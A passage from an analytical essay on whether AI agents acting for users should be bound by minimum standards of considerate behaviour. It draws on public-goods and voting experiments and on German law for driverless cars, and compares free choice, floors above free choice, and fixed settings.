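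When members decided individually, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or less. Even so, in most groups a minority used up the pool. Only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled, and none lasted until the fourth generation.

In another 20 games, members voted on how much each of them should take, and everyone received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools survived. The share of people who chose 10 units or less also rose to 88%.

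That rise makes a pool much more likely to last. Suppose that cooperators always choose 10 and everyone else chooses 20. Without a vote, the pool survives a generation only if all five members cooperate, which happens about 15% of the time if 68% of people are cooperators. With a vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance rises to 81%. At that rate, only about one pool in 25 would last for 15 generations. If 88% of people are cooperators, the chance with a vote is nearly 99% per generation, and about four pools in five last that long. Hauser and colleagues found a similar figure, 84%, when they simulated 15 generations from their participants' real decisions.

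Hauser and colleagues think people cooperated more because the vote assured them that nobody else would take advantage. People may also have been more willing to vote for taking 10 units instead of 20 because they would lose the other 10 only if their vote decided the result. Someone who decides alone to take 10 always loses the other 10.

The vote succeeded only because most voters cared about later groups. A selfish person would have voted to empty the pool, since the loss fell on people who had no vote. In an ordinary public goods game, even a free rider does best to vote for a rule that everyone give everything. Selfish patients who compete for the same slots likewise have a reason to support a limit. Selfish car dealers lack that reason to vote for making agents disclose faults, because the loss from hidden faults falls on buyers.

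In a further test, the vote bound only three of the five members, and the other two took what they liked. In the simulations, only 1.5% of these pools lasted for 15 generations. One person taking 20 units puts the total over the limit even if the other four take only 10 each. A floor that covers most users can therefore fail completely when the damage depends on a threshold. A partial floor would still help in the clinic queue, because every agent that stops hoarding frees some slots, whatever the others do.

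### Rules that leave some people free

Where no authority can impose a floor, people have to agree on one. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied this with 164 people in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In some groups, players could form an organization each round. They first announced whether they were willing to join, and it formed only if all the willing players then agreed. Its members had to give all 20 of their points and shared a cost of 2 points. Everyone else could give as little as they liked.

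In one version, each point given returned 0.4 to every player. If three players joined and the fourth gave nothing, the three would each have ended a round with about 23 points and the fourth with 44. Everyone would have had 20 if nobody gave, so three self-interested players should have gone ahead. But the organization went ahead only 23% of the time when three players were willing to join, compared with 69% when all four were. In the last five rounds, groups with four willing players went ahead 94% of the time.

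Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Even so, the option to form an organization more than doubled average giving, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In groups without the option, giving fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last.

The benefit was less clear when each point returned 0.65. Players gave an average of 14.1 points when they could form an organization and 12.4 when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In rounds where they could have formed one but didn't, they gave only 8.5. A failed attempt to agree may therefore be worse than no attempt, although the evidence is only marginally significant.

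Demanding rules can also put people off joining. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players formed a coalition when its rule made members take full account of each other's interests. Together, these experiments suggest that users would accept a demanding floor much more readily if it also bound the people they deal with. Many might reject a floor that did not bind their competitors, even if they would gain from it.

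### Rules people choose and rules they are given

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) tested whether the same rule works better when people have chosen it. In the experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, changing partners within the group. Each player got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator 10. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

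The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. A computer chose at random whether to count a group's votes or ignore them and decide on the fine by chance. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether the group or the computer had decided, but not how many had voted for it.

| In the next round | Cooperation with a fine chosen by vote | Cooperation with a fine imposed by the computer |
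|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |
| People who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| People who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, which explains part of the gap in the first row. To avoid this problem, the second row compares people who voted the same way. Supporters cooperated much more when the group had chosen the fine than when it was imposed, while opponents cooperated equally often in that first round either way.

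The imposed fine still helped a great deal. Only 15% cooperated in groups where the computer had decided against a fine. A vote wouldn't always have produced a fine, since 47% of the students voted no.

*The Democracy Effect* confirms the result with a different analysis of the same data. But it reports no such effect in an experiment where people's pay for a task didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore help mainly when people have to rely on each other. They did at Brown, where the fine was so weak that a player who expected nine partners in ten to cooperate would still have earned more by defecting.

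If software enforces a fixed floor, nobody has to worry about whether others will obey it. Owners' consent to the floor should then have less effect on how their agents behave, and more on whether the owners try to get around it.

### What a floor could get wrong

Someone has to decide what a considerate agent does, and informed people disagree. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, reports that an ethics commission advising the German government failed to agree on whether a car may hit a smaller group of people to spare a larger one. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's protection of human dignity forbids hitting the smaller group, but surveys show that the public strongly prefers saving the larger number. A vote would settle which rule applies, but the losers would have to live with a setting they consider wrong, perhaps for good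 reasons.

A floor can also be mistaken. Whoever limits each agent to one clinic slot may not have thought of a parent who needs appointments for three children on the same afternoon. A mistake in the floor affects everybody at once, whereas a mistake users make in their own settings affects only them, and others can learn from it. Suppose that in the four-player game the pot shrinks by a fifth instead of doubling, and nobody has noticed. If a rule makes everyone give 20 units, each player ends up with 16, but players who were free to choose could have kept all 20.

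Whoever controls the floor may use it for other purposes. A company that earns a commission from sellers could decide that hard bargaining by buyers' agents is inconsiderate, which would move money from buyers to sellers in the name of fairness. A government could make agents refuse to help with a lawful protest on the grounds that it might inconvenience other people. Such cases make OpenAI's reluctance to let its models act on the company's own view of the social good look more sensible. A short, public list of rules would be harder to abuse than a general duty to be considerate, but it would not cover as much selfish behaviour.

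Even when users can choose their own settings, the company still influences those settings by picking the defaults, which most users may never change. But users who object to a default can switch it off, which they couldn't do if it were fixed.

### Moving to another provider

Users who object to a floor can leave the company that imposes it. Suppose that in the earlier bargaining game, where a ruthless agent gets 70 from a fair one and leaves it 20, one company's agents always deal fairly and all the others press every advantage. If agents meet at random, their users earn the following on average:

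| Share of users with the company that has the floor | Its users earn | Other users earn | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | 42 | 13 |
| 60% | 38 | 54 | 16 |
| 90% | 47 | 66 | 19 |

Everyone earns more as the floor spreads, but leaving also becomes more tempting. The company is much like a contributor to a public good, since its floor helps its rivals' customers even more than its own. If customers switch to whichever company earns them more, the company with the floor will have to drop it or shrink.

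If a floor applies across the whole market, every user gets 50 and no company can offer 70. One company's floor could survive without a market-wide floor if other people recognised its agents and preferred to deal with them. It would then be a commitment like the moral AI in Ao and Wu's model, with the same risk that selfish users take advantage of it.

Users could avoid even a market-wide floor. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, run it on their own computer, and retrain it to remove the developer's limits. If 5% of users did this and pressed every advantage, the rest would still earn 48.5 on average, far more than the 30 they would earn if everyone pressed. A small share of users avoiding the floor would therefore do little direct damage, but conditional cooperators who hear about it may start looking for ways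 around the floor too.

The users most likely to leave are also the ones who make the most deals. Evading the floor gains a user at most 20 per deal, so someone who sells one car every six years has little reason to learn to run a model at home, while a dealer who sells 500 a year can hire somebody to do it.

For this reason, some minimum standards would work better if they were set outside the AI. For example, a clinic's limit on bookings and a dealer's liability for hidden faults apply whichever model the user runs.

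### What German law fixes for driverless cars

German law on autonomous driving, for example, sets a minimum standard for a whole market. Under a 2021 act, which Kirchmair calls the first comprehensive law of its kind, a driverless car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. The system must put human life ahead of other interests, and when it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not choose between people based on their personal characteristics.

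A decree added another rule in 2022, after a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not give those people's protection a lower priority than its occupants'. This rules out a setting that always protects the passenger. Because the rule applies to every manufacturer, Mercedes doesn't have to worry about losing customers to a rival whose cars favor their occupants more.

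The law has no explicit rule that a car in the tunnel must save the larger number by swerving to spare the five pedestrians, and no general ban on doing so. The car could apparently be legal whether it swerved or braked in its lane, as long as it hadn't been designed to favour the passenger.

Kirchmair thinks this leaves manufacturers too much freedom. Kirchmair argues that because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, neither companies nor private individuals should decide who is put at risk. Kirchmair also argues that a general instruction to reduce harm is too vague for software, which has to compare the probabilities of different injuries. A law requiring AI agents to "deal fairly" would have the same problem, since a programmer would still have to decide how many clinic slots that allows.

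Owners have very little room to choose. Under the decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the manufacturer applies for a permit, and the car has to weigh risks as the act requires. Anyone who later changes the car needs permission from the federal motor transport authority before using the change. If the car no longer meets the conditions because of an unapproved change, the authority must revoke the permit. It can also demand access to the manufacturer's software and algorithms.

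An owner therefore can't legally install a program that puts the passenger first. A manufacturer might conceivably get approval for a car that lets its owner choose between swerving and braking, if both options meet the law's requirements, but the owner couldn't add that choice without permission.

Germany's floor has faced little pressure from buyers so far. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, driverless cars may operate only in approved areas, and companies haven't introduced them in significant numbers. In early 2026 Mercedes and BMW announced that they would drop a less advanced system, which drives by itself but hands control back to the driver when necessary, because of high costs and low demand. The law is an example of how a state can write and enforce a floor, but we don't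 yet know whether the floor would survive if millions of owners wanted cars that put their owners first.

A floor like this would also be harder to enforce for AI agents than for cars. The transport authority can inspect a type of car before anyone drives it, but an agent's behaviour depends on its user's instructions as well as its model, and users can rewrite those instructions for every task.

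### Three ways to arrange the choice

A floor can set a minimum for everyone and leave people free to do more. The table compares this arrangement with free choice and with a single setting for all.

| | Free riders | Conditional cooperators | People with unusual but harmless values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free choice** | Choose selfish settings and benefit from other people's restraint | Cooperate while they expect others to, then do less | Choose what suits them |
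| **Free choice above a floor** | Do the minimum | Have protection from the worst treatment, but may still drift down to the minimum | Choose what suits them, unless the floor bans it by accident |
| **One setting for all** | Have to cooperate as much as everyone else | Don't need to worry about what others choose | Have to accept a setting designed for other people |

The decay model gives a rough idea of what a floor adds. Without a floor, the average ends at 0.22. If everyone has to give at least 0.2, the average ends at about 0.35. The free riders, who are 30% of users, directly add 0.06 of that increase. More than half of it comes from conditional cooperators, who respond to the higher average and give more than the floor requires.

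That improvement depends on conditional cooperators treating forced generosity like voluntary generosity. If they gave free riders no credit for forced generosity, the average would end at 0.28. In either case, the floor only limits the decline, and an average that starts at 0.70 still falls by at least half.

With a floor of 0.5, the average is 0.55, but only the unconditional cooperators give more than the minimum. Raising the floor therefore replaces more of the voluntary cooperation. Fixing everyone's setting at 0.7 would keep the average there and end the decline, but it would also prevent people who wanted to give everything from doing so.

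How much a rule harms people with unusual values depends on how much it covers. Two collectors of old cameras might enjoy having their agents haggle ruthlessly with each other, and nobody else would be worse off. If everyone's agent had to make moderate offers and split the difference, the collectors would lose their fun and nobody would gain. A rule that only stopped agents from hiding known faults would leave the collectors free to haggle and still protect the buyer of the car with the worn clutch.
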